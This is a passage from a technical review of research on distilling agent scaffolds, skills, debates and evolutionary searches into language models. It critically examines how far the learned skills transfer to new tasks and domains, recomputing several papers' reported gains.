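A student model can pass a test without the scaffold even if nothing it learned transfers to other domains, because the test stays in the same domain. For example, one student may have learned to compare its answers with the pre-filled cells before finishing a spreadsheet, while another may have learned to check any work against the examples provided. Both would pass on new spreadsheets, but only the more general check could also help in chemistry.

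*Harness-Zero* tested its models only in domains they had trained on. Each specialist was tested in its own domain, and the joint model had trained in all three. The result therefore shows that a model can absorb a scaffold and use what it learned on new instances of the same kinds of task, but it doesn't measure transfer between domains. The students also trained in the same minimal scaffold that they used in the test, so they didn't have to cope with an unfamiliar one, as the coding agents described earlier did. Ye and colleagues could measure transfer between domains without any new training by running each specialist on the other two domains and comparing its scores with the untrained model's.

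### Procedures and domain knowledge

Ye and colleagues conclude that a model learns procedures more easily than deep domain knowledge. The spreadsheet and AppWorld scaffolds mostly contain routines, such as inspecting a file before editing it and reading back the result, and both specialists beat the untrained model with its scaffold. The chemistry scaffold also contains a library of known reactions and a program that uses it to propose starting molecules, and the chemistry specialist still scored 8 points below the untrained model with that scaffold.

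Counts of individual behaviours support this reading. Ye and colleagues found 28 behaviours that the untrained model showed only with the specialised scaffold. On the same tasks, the specialists showed these behaviours an average of 85 percent of the time on spreadsheets, 58 percent in AppWorld and 89 percent in chemistry. The chemistry specialist adopted its routine most completely, validating molecules with the proper software in all 60 tasks where this behaviour counted, yet it was the only specialist to perform worse than its scaffold. It probably could check candidate molecules but too often failed to produce good ones.

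Another chemistry result supports the same conclusion. When the reviewer was given the correct answers instead of the notes, it got 98.6 percent of the training tasks right, up from 59.4 percent, but the student trained on those trajectories scored only half as high as the specialist. With the answers, the reviewer tended to take shortcuts that the student could not reuse because they depended on already knowing the molecule.

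The three domains differ in other ways, though. The chemistry student lost a working program as well as knowledge, and would have had to write a replacement from memory for every task. The reviewer also wrote 94 percent of the training text in chemistry, about half in spreadsheets and 13 percent in AppWorld. The less the reviewer wrote, the better the specialist did relative to its scaffold, with differences of −8.0 points in chemistry, +5.0 in spreadsheets and +10.7 in AppWorld. The on-policy explanation from the mathematics experiments would also predict this order, since it holds that models learn better from text close to their own. Three domains are too few to separate the two explanations, but varying how much the reviewer rewrites within a single domain would help.

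If procedures are indeed easier to absorb, that is encouraging for transfer, because a procedure such as reading back a result is useful in almost any domain, whereas a reaction library only helps in chemistry. It also suggests a division of labour.

### General skills inside, specific skills outside

*Skill0.5* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained general skills into the weights and left task-specific ones in the prompt. A skill here is a piece of written advice. A general skill might be to search a room systematically, and a task-specific one to take a heated object straight to its destination. When new tasks arrive, developers can replace skills in the prompt more easily than skills in the weights.

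For each training task, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct first makes eight attempts with only specific skills in its prompt. If all eight fail, it tries again with general skills added. Training then teaches the model to give the successful retries the same token probabilities without the general skills in its prompt as it gave them with those skills. If some of the first eight attempts succeed, but the success rate is no higher than the recent average, the model gets ordinary GRPO training on that task.

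Tasks with higher success rates get an extra check. The model attempts them with no skills at all, and the method calculates

u = (success rate with specific skills) − (success rate without any skills).

If u is 0, the model has probably memorised the task and is ignoring its instructions. The method lowers the advantage of attempts at tasks where u is below the recent average, so that the model keeps relying on the prompt.

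Zhu and colleagues trained on three of ALFWorld's six types of household chores (placing, cooling and cleaning objects) and tested on the other three (examining an object under a lamp, heating an object, and placing two objects). On WebShop they held out three of seven product categories, and they call the held-out sets on both benchmarks out-of-distribution. The comparison includes *SKILL0* (2026), which gradually withdraws all skills from the prompt during training so that they end up in the weights, and SkillRL, which keeps them all in the prompt.

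| Method | ALFWorld, trained chores | ALFWorld, new chores | WebShop, trained categories | WebShop, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.7 | 18.9 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| GRPO without skills | 80.5 | 43.4 | 33.6 | 32.3 |
| All skills in the prompt (SkillRL) | 90.8 | 45.3 | 38.3 | 36.7 |
| All skills in the weights (*SKILL0*) | 85.1 | 39.6 | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| General in the weights, specific in the prompt (*Skill0.5*) | 93.1 | 58.5 | 40.4 | 40.6 |

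*Skill0.5* scores highest in every column, and its lead is largest on the new chores. Judging by the percentages, that test had only 53 tasks, of which *Skill0.5* solved 31 and SkillRL solved 24. Removing the check on memorised tasks lowered *Skill0.5*'s score on new chores to 52.8, and removing the training on general skills lowered it to 50.9. These drops are only three and four tasks, so they are weak evidence that both parts are needed. On the trained chores, the same removals lowered the score by 3.5 and 8.0 points.

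GRPO without skills raised the score on new chores from 18.9 to 43.4. More than half of *Skill0.5*'s gain over the untrained model could therefore come from practice in the same house with the same actions, which fits Xi and colleagues' finding of strong transfer within an environment. The rest could come from the prompt, because *Skill0.5* received written skills for the new chores during the test. Testing *Skill0.5* on those chores without the written skills would show what the general skills in its weights contribute. On WebShop, new categories were about as easy as trained ones for every method, so the change of category hardly tests transfer.

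The failures of the other methods suggest why the division might help. In two cases, a habit from training overrode a new instruction. A SkillRL agent told to put a hot potato in the fridge heated the potato and carried it there, but then cooled it, as it had learned to do in the cooling chores. A *SKILL0* agent told to switch on a desk lamp tried to pick the lamp up.

*SkillCore* (Liu, Ai and colleagues, 2026) measured a related side effect. The researchers took records of real users' agents, deleted the general skills and the calls that loaded them, and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the remaining actions. On tasks where the original agent had loaded a specific skill, the model called for one 50.0 percent of the time before training and 13.2 percent after. Adding some records with skill calls left in restored the rate to 52.6 percent, but reduced the improvement in work that relied on general skills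 from 54.4 to 42.8 percent, as graded by another model. (The paper's abstract gives the higher figure for the mixed version.) Some of the improvement may be transfer, because the test included skills absent from the training data. However, the test replayed recorded tool results for at most three rounds, so it could not show whether the agent would have finished the job.

### Distilling a debate

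Debate scaffolds contain little domain knowledge, which makes them better candidates for transfer. In *AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026; not the group behind the survey), five copies of a model solved a problem separately, then read one another's reasoning and revised their own for up to three rounds. The researchers kept reasoning that ended in the right answer, especially where a copy had corrected itself, and compared three ways of training a smaller student model on it.

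The simplest method was SFT on correct reasoning and its final answer. The second gave the student up to three correct solutions to each problem, chosen for their different reasoning. The third aimed to teach critique and revision. It used the debates to train a *process reward model*, which scores each reasoning step higher if it is consistent with the debate's consensus. The student then wrote its own solutions, and GRPO reinforced the ones that scored well.

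The student models were trained on either mathematics or medical exam questions and tested on both. Luo and colleagues report average gains of 4 to 6 percent in-domain and 1 to 3 percent out-of-domain. In the next table, only a change of subject counts as a new domain. The table shows average score changes, in points, for five students distilled from debates between copies of Qwen3-32B. Each average covers 20 results.

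| Training | Same subject | Other subject | Other-subject scores that rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | +1.8 | +0.4 | 13 of 20 |
| Varied solutions | +3.9 | +0.6 | 10 of 20 |
| Critique and revision | +3.0 | +2.0 | 20 of 20 |

Critique and revision transferred best to other subjects, averaging about 1.4 points more than varied solutions, although varied solutions gave the larger gain in the subject used for training. Much of the average gain from critique and revision comes from one student, Gemma-7B, which gained 12.3 points on school mathematics after training on medicine. Without that result, the average gain falls to 1.4 points, still the highest of the three.

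Much of the variety in a debate may also be redundant for the student model. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Overtaught, Underlearned*, grouped correct solutions that the student represented similarly and trained it on one from each group. This removed nearly 40 percent of the solutions, but on the kinds of task used in training, the students scored within half a point of an earlier method that used all the solutions.

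Critique and revision may have transferred best for reasons other than learning to criticise. It was the only one of the three methods in which the student learned from its own text, so it differs from the others in the same two ways that RLVR differed from SFT in the mathematics experiments. More frequent self-checking is also unlikely to explain the difference in transfer. When a separate model graded the students' reasoning for self-checking, the scores were 2.41 before training, 4.04 after training on varied solutions and 4.07 after critique and revision.

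Some of the gains look like elicitation or a learned answer format, because they barely depend on what the student studied. After critique-and-revision training, Gemma-7B scored between 62.5 and 63.6 on school mathematics, whether it had trained on medicine or on any of three mathematics datasets. Llama-3-8B rose from 56.9 to about 61 on the medical questions with every dataset. Fine-tuning Llama on answers alone, without reasoning or debate, raised its medical score to between 60.3 and 60.8, but fine-tuning Gemma on medical answers alone lowered its mathematics score by 2.6 points.

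Luo and colleagues also took student models trained on school mathematics and tested them on three kinds of open-ended question answering and summarising that none of the training had included. The larger students improved most. On meeting summaries, Qwen3-8B rose from 14.9 to 17.8 and Llama-3-8B from 13.1 to 14.9, while the smallest student gained little. These scores measure how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a change in length or style could raise them even if the model understood the meeting no better.

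The size of the teacher may matter more than the debate. When a Qwen3-8B student learned by critique and revision from debates between copies of Qwen3-8B, the student's scores in the other subject rose by an average of only 0.1 points. With debates between copies of Qwen3-32B, the same student gained 1.2 points. To isolate the effect of debate, researchers would have to train a matching student on solutions written by a single Qwen3-32B.

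## Distilling evolutionary search across optimization problems

An evolutionary search can make hundreds of thousands of attempts at one problem, each building on earlier results, whereas a debate scaffold improves one answer over a few rounds. Novikov and colleagues proposed distilling such searches when they introduced AlphaEvolve, and other groups have since trained models on them. A model trained this way could learn tricks for one problem or a more general skill at improving programs.

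### How the search works

Each round of an evolutionary search takes a program, called the *parent*, from a database, has the model change it, and scores and stores the result. The model often responds with edits, each specifying a passage to find and its replacement. The scaffold runs the changed program under a time limit.

If the scaffold kept only the highest-scoring programs, the database would soon fill with near-copies. OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, sorts programs into cells by features such as complexity, so a new program has to beat only the one already in its cell. It also divides the database into "islands" that develop separately and occasionally exchange their best programs. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su et al., 2025) reports that, on the puzzle of packing 26 circles into a square, ranking programs by score alone lowered the average result over three runs from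 2.35 to 2.05.

The largest improvements in such a search can come from a change of method. The first circle-packing program places the circles in rings and scores 0.96. One of the best evolved programs treats every circle's centre (x, y) and radius r as unknowns and passes them to a standard numerical optimizer, with the condition

(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²

for every pair, so that no two circles overlap. It scores 2.63598, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. Handing a problem to an optimizer also works well far from circle packing, so a model that learned this one move could improve on many other problems.

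### Training on the problem being searched

Wang and colleagues updated the model's weights while the search was running. In each training step, the scaffold draws 32 parent programs and the model writes 16 replies for each. GRPO then makes the better replies more likely. The reward is −0.4 for a reply with no edit, −0.3 for an edit that changes nothing, −0.2 for a program that produces no solution, and −0.1 for an invalid solution. For any other program, the reward is its score, rescaled on some problems. Copies of stored programs are penalized so that the model can't get a good reward by repeating the best program so far.

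The database makes this kind of training possible. Suppose a good program is eight improvements away and the model has a one in ten chance of finding each. If the model always starts from the first program, it has a one in 100 million chance of making all eight in a single reply. With the database, it can start from the latest stored program and has a one in ten chance of making the next improvement, so training can regularly reinforce successes. When Wang and colleagues always started from the first program, the trained model did worse than an untrained model with the database.

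They trained ProRL-1.5B-v2, a later version of the 1.5-billion-parameter Nvidia model mentioned earlier, separately on three problems. One is circle packing. Another, the third autocorrelation inequality, is to find a function whose convolution with itself has the lowest possible peak relative to the square of the function's integral. The last is to find a 29-by-29 matrix of +1s and −1s with the largest possible determinant. The table gives averages over three runs.

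| Problem | Untrained, same number of programs | Untrained, three times as many | Trained on that problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.03 | 2.10 | 2.35 |
| Autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.683 | 1.677 | 1.641 |
| Determinant (higher is better) | 0.326 | 0.492 | 0.481 |

To test transfer, Wang and colleagues took a checkpoint from the best circle-packing run and, without further training, used it to search for solutions to problems it had not seen. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these were autocorrelation and the determinant. The average results were better than the untrained model's and often as good as those of models trained directly on the new problem. The best results improved slightly. Wang and colleagues show these results only as curves, but judging by their table, matching direct training would mean a gain of about 0.04 on autocorrelation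 and 0.15 on the determinant for the same number of programs.

This is weak evidence, because all the transfer results come from one checkpoint, chosen from the most successful of three training runs. Repeating the searches with different random seeds measures how much the searches vary, but doesn't test whether another training run would transfer equally well. The searches also vary widely. On the determinant problem, three searches with the untrained model ended at 0.15, 0.34 and 0.50 after the same number of programs.

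Wang and colleagues ran a control experiment to test whether the model had only learned to write edits in the right form. They trained it on the autocorrelation problem with a reward of 1 for any reply that changed the program. Its average was 1.678, no better than without training. But the control gave the full reward even to programs that crashed or ran out of time, so it does not rule out the possibility that a model trained on circle packing simply learned to write numerical programs that finish within the time limit, which would help on all three problems.

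Researchers who train a model during a search rarely check for transfer, because they usually want the solution, not the model. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) makes this priority explicit. Its method, TTT-Discover, stores attempts, reuses promising ones as starting points and updates the model's weights after each round, but returns only the best solution. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) describes a variant that trains only a small guidance model, which suggests high-level changes for a much larger model to turn into code. Trying the guidance model on a second problem, with the same larger model writing the code, would test whether search strategy transfers separately from programming skill.

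### Practice on 355 problems

Lee and colleagues trained their students before the search began, on records of a teacher searching many other problems. The teacher, a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, had searched each of the 371 tasks three times. To stop the heavily recorded tasks from dominating, they used only one run per task and kept only the steps that raised the score. They also left out 16 tasks. They then ran SFT on the remaining 30,445 steps from 355 tasks to produce four students with 2, 4, 8 and 9 billion parameters.

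They then put each student into OpenEvolve for 100 rounds on a test task and recorded the best score it reached. Lee and colleagues describe the skill they want to distil as knowing what to change, what to keep and when to backtrack. In these tests, though, the scaffold selected the parent program, which determined when the search returned to an older idea. The tests could therefore show improvement only in how well the students proposed the next change.

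The abstract reports an average gain of 10.22 percent over 22 held-out tasks, but that figure is close to the 9-billion-parameter student's average over only ten of them. Those ten come from the paper's main table, which covers eleven tasks in mathematics, algorithm design and computer-system performance. The average excludes one task on which most untrained models scored zero. The other eleven held-out tasks cover competitive programming and a set of numerical routines. The next table recalculates the averages from the gains on the ten tasks.

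| Student | Mean gain | Median gain | Tasks improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 1.6% | 0.2% | 8 of 10 | +22.5% (circle packing) | −16.2% (determinant) |
| 4B | 3.5% | 1.6% | 9 of 10 | +74.3% (Transaction) | −62.0% (determinant) |
| 8B | 3.2% | 2.0% | 10 of 10 | +10.9% (determinant) | None |
| 9B | 10.2% | 1.9% | 9 of 10 | +65.1% (circle packing) | −0.3% (EPLB) |

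Circle packing contributes 65.1 of the 101.8 percentage points summed to calculate the 9B student's average gain. Excluding it lowers the mean gain to 4.1 percent, and also excluding the determinant problem lowers it to 2.0 percent. The 4B student's mean includes two extreme results that nearly cancel, a gain of 74.3 percent on Transaction (a systems task) and a loss of 62.0 percent on the determinant problem. Without them, the mean is 2.8 percent.

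The large circle-packing gain also depends on an unusually low starting point. The untrained 9B model scored 1.17, below the untrained 2B model's 1.25 and the 4B model's 1.68. If the 9B model had started at 1.68, the student's score of 1.94 would be a gain of 15 percent. Lee and colleagues give one score per model and task, with no measure of variation between searches. A single search is an unreliable baseline for this problem, since three searches with Wang and colleagues' untrained model ended between 1.86 and 2.25 even after 307,200 programs each.

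Percentage changes in raw score are also a poor measure of a model's progress. On the Erdős minimum overlap problem, the 9B student improved from 0.385512 to 0.381100, or 1.1 percent. The best human result in the comparison is 0.380927, so the student closed 96 percent of the gap between its starting score and that result. Its 65 percent gain on circle packing closed 52 percent of the gap.

Counting improvements avoids both problems. Across the four students, 36 of the 40 scores rose, which would be very unlikely if the training had no effect. Eight of those gains are smaller than 0.1 percent, so the count supports a general improvement but not a large one.

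The effect is clearer in competitive programming, where each of six problems has a score from 0 to 100.

| Student | Average before | Average after | Problems that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 0.00 | 6.12 | 5 of 6 |
| 4B | 14.52 | 31.97 | 4 of 6 |
| 8B | 24.21 | 24.56 | 1 of 6 |
| 9B | 32.46 | 46.01 | 5 of 6 |

Nearly all of the 9B student's gain came from three problems, where its scores rose from 55.1 to 86.1, from 27.6 to 58.8 and from 5.8 to 22.1. The 8B student, which started from an older Qwen model, barely changed on average and got worse on three problems. The 2B model scored zero on every problem before training, so some of its gain probably came from learning to write programs that the judge would accept.

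### How new the test tasks were

Lee and colleagues tried to keep the test tasks separate from the training tasks, but they do not name the 16 tasks they left out. Several test tasks closely resemble tasks in the full collection.

| Test task | Related task in the collection |
|---|---|
| Packing circles in a square | Packing circles in a rectangle |
| First and second autocorrelation inequalities | Third autocorrelation inequality |
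| Two-dimensional convolution | One-dimensional convolution |
| ahc039, a contest puzzle about fishing | The same puzzle, from another benchmark |

In the fishing puzzle, the goal is to find a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides that encloses many mackerel and few sardines. The collection includes the puzzle under two names, so leaving out one copy would not have kept it out of training. The four students' scores on it still changed by only −0.15, +1.80, +0.02 and +0.03 percent, so if the second copy was in the training data, it hardly helped. Near-duplicates therefore may not explain much of the average gain, although the rectangle task and the collection's other geometry problems could still have contributed to the circle-packing result.

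The competitive-programming tests are also close to the training data. The FrontierCS benchmark supplied 172 of the 371 tasks in the collection, and five of the six test problems come from a later release of that benchmark. The problems are new, but the students had trained on the same kind of problem and scoring. On the scale of distances set out at the start, this is transfer to new tasks in the same domain.

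The four systems tasks (EPLB, PRISM, LLM-SQL and Transaction) do not obviously resemble any of the training tasks, so they are the best test of more distant transfer. Fifteen of the 16 scores rose, with a mean gain of 3.4 percent for the 8B student and 2.6 percent for the 9B student. These gains are small, but they are more consistent with a modest general improvement than with memorisation of a few solutions.

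The 4B student's 74.3 percent gain on Transaction deserves less weight. Its score of 4,762 was well above the 4,274 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached in the same scaffold, which suggests luck. The untrained 4B model scored 2,732, below the starting program's 2,825. A search that reports its best program should never finish below its starting point, so the measurements for this task may vary from run to run.

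### Techniques or skill at searching

A student may propose better changes because it has learned to use the history of a search or because it has picked up techniques from a much larger teacher. The two examples Lee and colleagues discuss seem to fit the second explanation better. On two-dimensional convolution, the 9B student rewrote a program to use JAX, a library for fast numerical computing that appears often in the training programs. On a programming-contest problem, the untrained model kept returning to one approach, while the student tried methods common in recommender systems and numerical optimization.

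Applying a learned technique in a new field is a kind of transfer, but it would not require any skill specific to evolutionary search. One control would be to train another student on the same teacher programs, but without the parent programs, earlier scores and error messages in the prompts. If that student did equally well, the search records would have been useful mainly as a collection of good code.

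The effect of poor training steps gives some evidence about what SFT taught, since SFT makes the model imitate failed changes as readily as successful ones. An 8B student trained on every kind of step did worse than the untrained model on the Erdős problem and the first two autocorrelation inequalities. On the first inequality, it finished with 1.5186, exactly the starting program's score, so 100 rounds of search had produced no improvement. Its Erdős score of 0.492 was barely better than the starting program's 0.495.

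Lee and colleagues found that failed steps became useful when labelled as failures in training. They gave two students a further stage of preference learning, which makes improving steps more likely and harmful steps less likely. The 8B student's competitive-programming average rose from 24.6 to 37.3, and the 4B student's from 32.0 to 36.3. Both also improved on the two autocorrelation inequalities, but the 8B student became slightly worse on the Erdős problem.

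Lee and colleagues report that, after this stage, the 8B student beat the best human results on both inequalities. On the second, where higher is better, it scored 0.9146, compared with the human record of 0.9015 that they cite. Wang and colleagues cite a later human record of 0.9414, which the student did not reach.

Practice on more tasks also seems to help. Lee and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.1 percent after increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355. They show the trend for the second autocorrelation inequality, PRISM and, again, circle packing. The larger sets also contained more training steps, so they would need to vary the number of tasks while keeping the number of steps fixed to find out whether variety caused the improvement.

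These tests also don't show whether the students can use what they learned in another scaffold. The main tests used OpenEvolve, the same scaffold that produced the training records, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may not carry over to stronger search scaffolds. This is worth testing because some of the software-repair agents described earlier lost most or all of their gains when the scaffold changed.

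### After training on the target problem

Training on many problems might give a model a head start when it later trains on a single problem. Lee and colleagues tested this with nanodiscover, an open-source reproduction of TTT-Discover. They ran the 8B student and the untrained Qwen3-8B for 50 epochs each on three problems.

| Problem | Untrained model in ordinary search | Student in ordinary search | Untrained model after target training | Student after target training |
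|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.403585 | 0.381236 | 0.380956 | 0.380948 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 1.797576 | 1.822617 | 2.635983 | 2.635983 |
| Packing 32 circles (higher is better) | – | – | 2.939573 | 2.939573 |

Training on the target almost eliminated the student's advantage. On the Erdős problem, its lead shrank from 0.022 to 0.000008. On both circle-packing problems, the two models finished with the same score to six decimal places.

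Lee and colleagues describe the Erdős result as a 3.2 percent improvement, but the student's score of 0.380948 is only 0.002 percent lower than the untrained model's 0.380956. They also say that the student performed best on circle packing, without mentioning there that the untrained model tied with it. With the original version of TTT-Discover, the untrained model scored 0.380932 on the Erdős problem, which is better than the student's score. Switching implementations therefore changed the score three times as much as distillation did.

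Both models already score at the best known level on circle packing, so neither has much room to pull ahead. But a student that reached the same score in half as many epochs would still be useful, because Lee and colleagues estimate that the original TTT-Discover costs about 500 dollars per task. Comparing how many epochs each model needs to reach a given score would test whether the student learns faster.

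### Learning which experiments to run

An evolutionary search can test thousands of programs cheaply, but a search for a drug may allow only a few dozen tests. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, used a scaffold for this situation. A language model proposes many candidates, and a statistical model called a *surrogate* predicts each one's score from the results so far, along with the uncertainty of the prediction. One rule for choosing what to test is to give each candidate x the value

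a(x) = μ(x) + √β σ(x),

where μ is the predicted score, σ is the uncertainty and β sets how much to favour uncertain candidates. With β = 1, a candidate with a predicted score of 7.5 and an uncertainty of 1.0 gets 8.5. It ranks above a safer one with a predicted score of 8.0 and an uncertainty of 0.2. For molecules, which have two competing scores, Yu and colleagues used a related rule based on expected improvement.

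The student, Qwen3.5-9B, learned by SFT to propose the candidates that the surrogate valued most in a larger model's searches. In the evolutionary-search experiments, the students instead imitated changes that had already raised the score. A candidate can be worth testing for the information it would provide, even if it scores poorly.

In the main transfer test without written reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained the student on searches for one molecular task and tested it on another, designing molecules that bind to KRAS G12D, a mutant form of a protein involved in many cancers. Two computer models scored the molecules, and the overall result measures the quality of the range of trade-offs between the two scores that a search found in 80 tests. The average result over five runs rose from 16.5 (standard deviation 5.9) before training to 22.3 (standard deviation 3.8) after it.

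The difference of 5.8 has a standard error of about 3.1. With so few runs, the 95 percent confidence interval is roughly −2 to 13. The result favours transfer but is also compatible with no effect.

The two tasks were also similar, since both involved writing molecules in the same notation inside the same scaffold. Yu and colleagues do not identify the source task for this experiment, but they also report results for KRAS G12C, a mutant that differs from G12D by a single amino acid. If G12C was the source, many of the same molecular fragments would suit both targets. Yu and colleagues argue that the student cannot have succeeded by memorising the source task's final molecules, because the test task was different. That argument is much weaker if good molecules for one target are also good for the other.

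A second student learned to write a short rationale before each proposal and reached 26.7 ± 2.6 on G12D. Its lead over the untrained model is unlikely to be due to chance, but the untrained model wrote no rationale in this comparison, so part of the gain may come from reasoning before answering. In the study's machine-learning task, reasoning alone helped the untrained model about as much as fine-tuning without reasoning did.

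In a more demanding test, Yu and colleagues trained the student on molecules and machine-learning experiments, then had it design antibody sequences against five targets. The table gives the average simulated binding strength, where higher is better.

| Model | Average over five targets |
|---|---|
| Untrained, without reasoning | 102.6 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 104.4 |
| Trained on molecules and machine-learning experiments | 104.7 |
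| Trained on a mixture that included antibodies | 105.5 |

Yu and colleagues emphasise that the student matched the antibody-trained model on four of the five targets. But the untrained model with reasoning was nearly as good on average, so matching the antibody-trained model takes little improvement. Training in other domains added only 0.3 points, compared with 1.1 for training that included antibodies.

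On the fifth target, the student scored 89.4, compared with 94.6 for the antibody-trained model and 90.9 for the untrained one. Yu and colleagues found from the models' written reasoning that the antibody-trained model composed a new sequence, while the other student picked one from a list of candidates. They conclude that skill at choosing experiments transfers between domains but skill at designing molecules or proteins does not. *Harness-Zero* similarly reports that its student absorbed procedures more easily than chemical knowledge, but the contrast Yu and colleagues draw rests on a single target. The surrogate also still supplied predictions in every test, so a student that had learned only to follow them could have done equally well.

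## Training models to propose machine-learning experiments

Yu and colleagues' student could rely on a surrogate's predictions in every test. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a predictor only while training their student. The student then proposed changes to the training of small language models without the predictor, and they actually ran each proposal.

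### Predicted results as the reward

Each task specifies a small language model, a training budget and a default recipe, which covers the architecture, the training objective and the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights). The proposer, Qwen3.8-27B, reads the task and the results of some earlier experiments on it, then suggests a change, such as a different learning-rate schedule. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turns the suggestion into code. If the default recipe ends with a loss of b and the changed recipe with a loss of ℓ, the gain is

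g = b − ℓ.

Measuring one gain means training a model from scratch, and reinforcement learning needs thousands of these measurements. Lin and colleagues estimate that measuring 25,600 gains would cost more than $16 million, assuming every run costs as much as a run on one of their largest tasks. At the average cost of the runs they carried out, the total would be about $5 million, still far more than the roughly $40,000 they spent on real runs and predictions.

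They therefore had another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Sol, predict the gains. Its weights stay fixed, but its prompt contains the results of 100 real experiments. The main part of the reward is

r = ĝ / τ, limited to the range from −6 to 6,

where ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is the typical size of differences on that task. If τ is 0.004, a predicted gain of 0.010 earns 2.5. A proposal that repeats an earlier one scores below every new proposal, and unusual kinds of change earn a small bonus.

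GPT-6 Sol scored about 24,600 proposals over 96 training steps. At three points during training, Lin and colleagues ran 31 to 38 of the highest-rated proposals as real experiments and added the results to the model's prompt. The whole procedure used 200 real experiments.

### Gains on held-out tasks

The tasks come from eight model families. Four are autoregressive models, which write text from left to right, and four are diffusion models, which fill in hidden words. Lin and colleagues used 40 tasks for training and held out 10, which differ from the training tasks only in model size or training budget. For example, they trained on tasks that give a small OLMo-3 model 8 or 16 billion tokens of text, and held out tasks that give the same model 2 or 4 billion.

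Each proposer made four proposals in each of 60 autoregressive test situations from seven tasks and 18 diffusion situations from three tasks. The autoregressive gains are in thousandths of a bit per byte. Bits per byte is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The diffusion gains are in hundredths of a nat per token, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Proposer | Autoregressive, average | Autoregressive, best of four | Diffusion, average |
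|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 11.39 | −4.18 |
| Untrained, with 300 past results in its prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 4.03 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 1.98 |
| GPT-6 Sol, with 300 past results in its prompt | 6.15 | 11.27 | 4.94 |
| SFT on 300 past proposals | −12.19 | 5.51 | −3.09 |
| SFT on the successful proposals only | −22.95 | 9.69 | −3.72 |
| Reinforcement learning on predicted gains | 17.06 | 23.40 | 7.10 |

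The trained model's autoregressive average of 17.06 amounts to a 1.3 percent lower loss. The untrained model's average was below 0, the score for leaving the recipe unchanged, so its proposals did more harm than good. Part of the improvement came from avoiding bad changes, as the share of harmful proposals fell from 70 to 39 percent. But avoiding bad changes could not by itself have raised the average above 0. The trained model's average is also higher than the untrained model's best of four, so training did more than save a few attempts, although the untrained model might still make proposals this good if given many more attempts.

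The gains were very uneven across families.

| Family | Test situations | Untrained | GPT-6 Sol | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.72 | 5.54 | 7.39 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.53 | 20.19 | 67.58 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −11.28 | −1.40 | −1.89 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.12 | 5.85 | 15.15 |

Qwen3 accounted for a fifth of the situations but 79 percent of the trained model's total gain. Without Qwen3, the trained model averaged 4.42 and GPT-6 Sol averaged 3.09. The trained model beat GPT-6 Sol in only 57 percent of the autoregressive situations, so its large average lead comes from big wins in a few of them. On NanoChat, its proposals were slightly worse than making no change.

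### A model family left out of training

To test transfer to a new family, Lin and colleagues trained another proposer without Qwen3 tasks and removed all Qwen3 results from the predictor's prompt. The new proposer averaged 53.72 on Qwen3, compared with 3.53 for the untrained model and 20.19 for GPT-6 Sol. The proposer trained with Qwen3 tasks had averaged 67.58, so the new one achieved 78 percent of that proposer's improvement over the untrained model.

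This is strong transfer, but to a similar setting. Although Qwen3 has its own architecture, tokenizer and default recipe, Lin and colleagues trained and tested its models on the same text as the OLMo-3 and Marin models, at similar sizes. The trained proposer beat GPT-6 Sol in 62.5 percent of 12 test situations from two tasks, counting ties as half. Every proposer saw some real Qwen3 results in its test prompt, so those results don't explain the lead, but they did give the trained proposer some evidence about Qwen3.

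Much of the gain might come from learning to propose a single change, a switch to an optimizer with "orthogonalised" momentum. In the main experiment, the share of OLMo-3 proposals that made this switch rose from 7 to 78 percent during training. In the tests, the switch improved the result in 93 percent of the OLMo-3 proposals that made it and in all of the Qwen3 proposals that did. A proposer that had learned only this on OLMo-3 could therefore do well on Qwen3 too. Counting how many of the successful Qwen3 proposals made the switch would show how much else the proposer had learned.

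The proposer's task was also narrow. It chose from a defined set of recipe settings, although it could combine them, pick new values and suggest some new variants. It could not change the data, model size or training budget, and GPT-6 Astra wrote any new code. The test models had at most 486 million parameters. Each test covered single proposals, so the proposer never had to plan a series of experiments or interpret its own results. The transfer was therefore to a new task in the same domain.

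### Why imitating past proposals failed

SFT on past proposals made the model worse, even though putting the same 300 results in its prompt helped. In the prompt, the model saw each proposal with its measured gain and could compare successes with failures. In SFT, it learned to write the proposals, only 114 of which had improved on the default recipe. Lin and colleagues had also designed the proposals to cover many kinds of change. Because they were not the best responses to the earlier results shown with them in training, they could not teach the model how to choose an experiment based on such results.

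Training on only the 114 successes lowered the autoregressive average further, from −12.19 to −22.95. NanoChat caused that fall, with an average of −50.55. Without NanoChat, the model trained on successes averages −12.0 and the one trained on everything −14.0, both worse than the untrained model's −6.6. Each success shows only that a change worked once in one family, so training on successes alone gives the model no sign that the same change may be harmful in another. The filter also left only 76 autoregressive examples.

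SFT may still be able to teach a model to propose experiments, despite these results. Reinforcement learning had about 24,600 scored proposals to learn from, all written by the model itself, while SFT had at most 300. A closer comparison would run SFT on the model's own proposals that the predictor rated highly.

### How an uncorrected predictor became worse than chance

Lin and colleagues measured how often the predictor picked the better of two proposals for the same situation, a test on which guessing would be right half the time. When the predictor kept its original 100 results throughout training, its accuracy fell from 72 percent at step 16 to 37 percent at step 128. In the corrected version, accuracy was still 61 percent at step 128.

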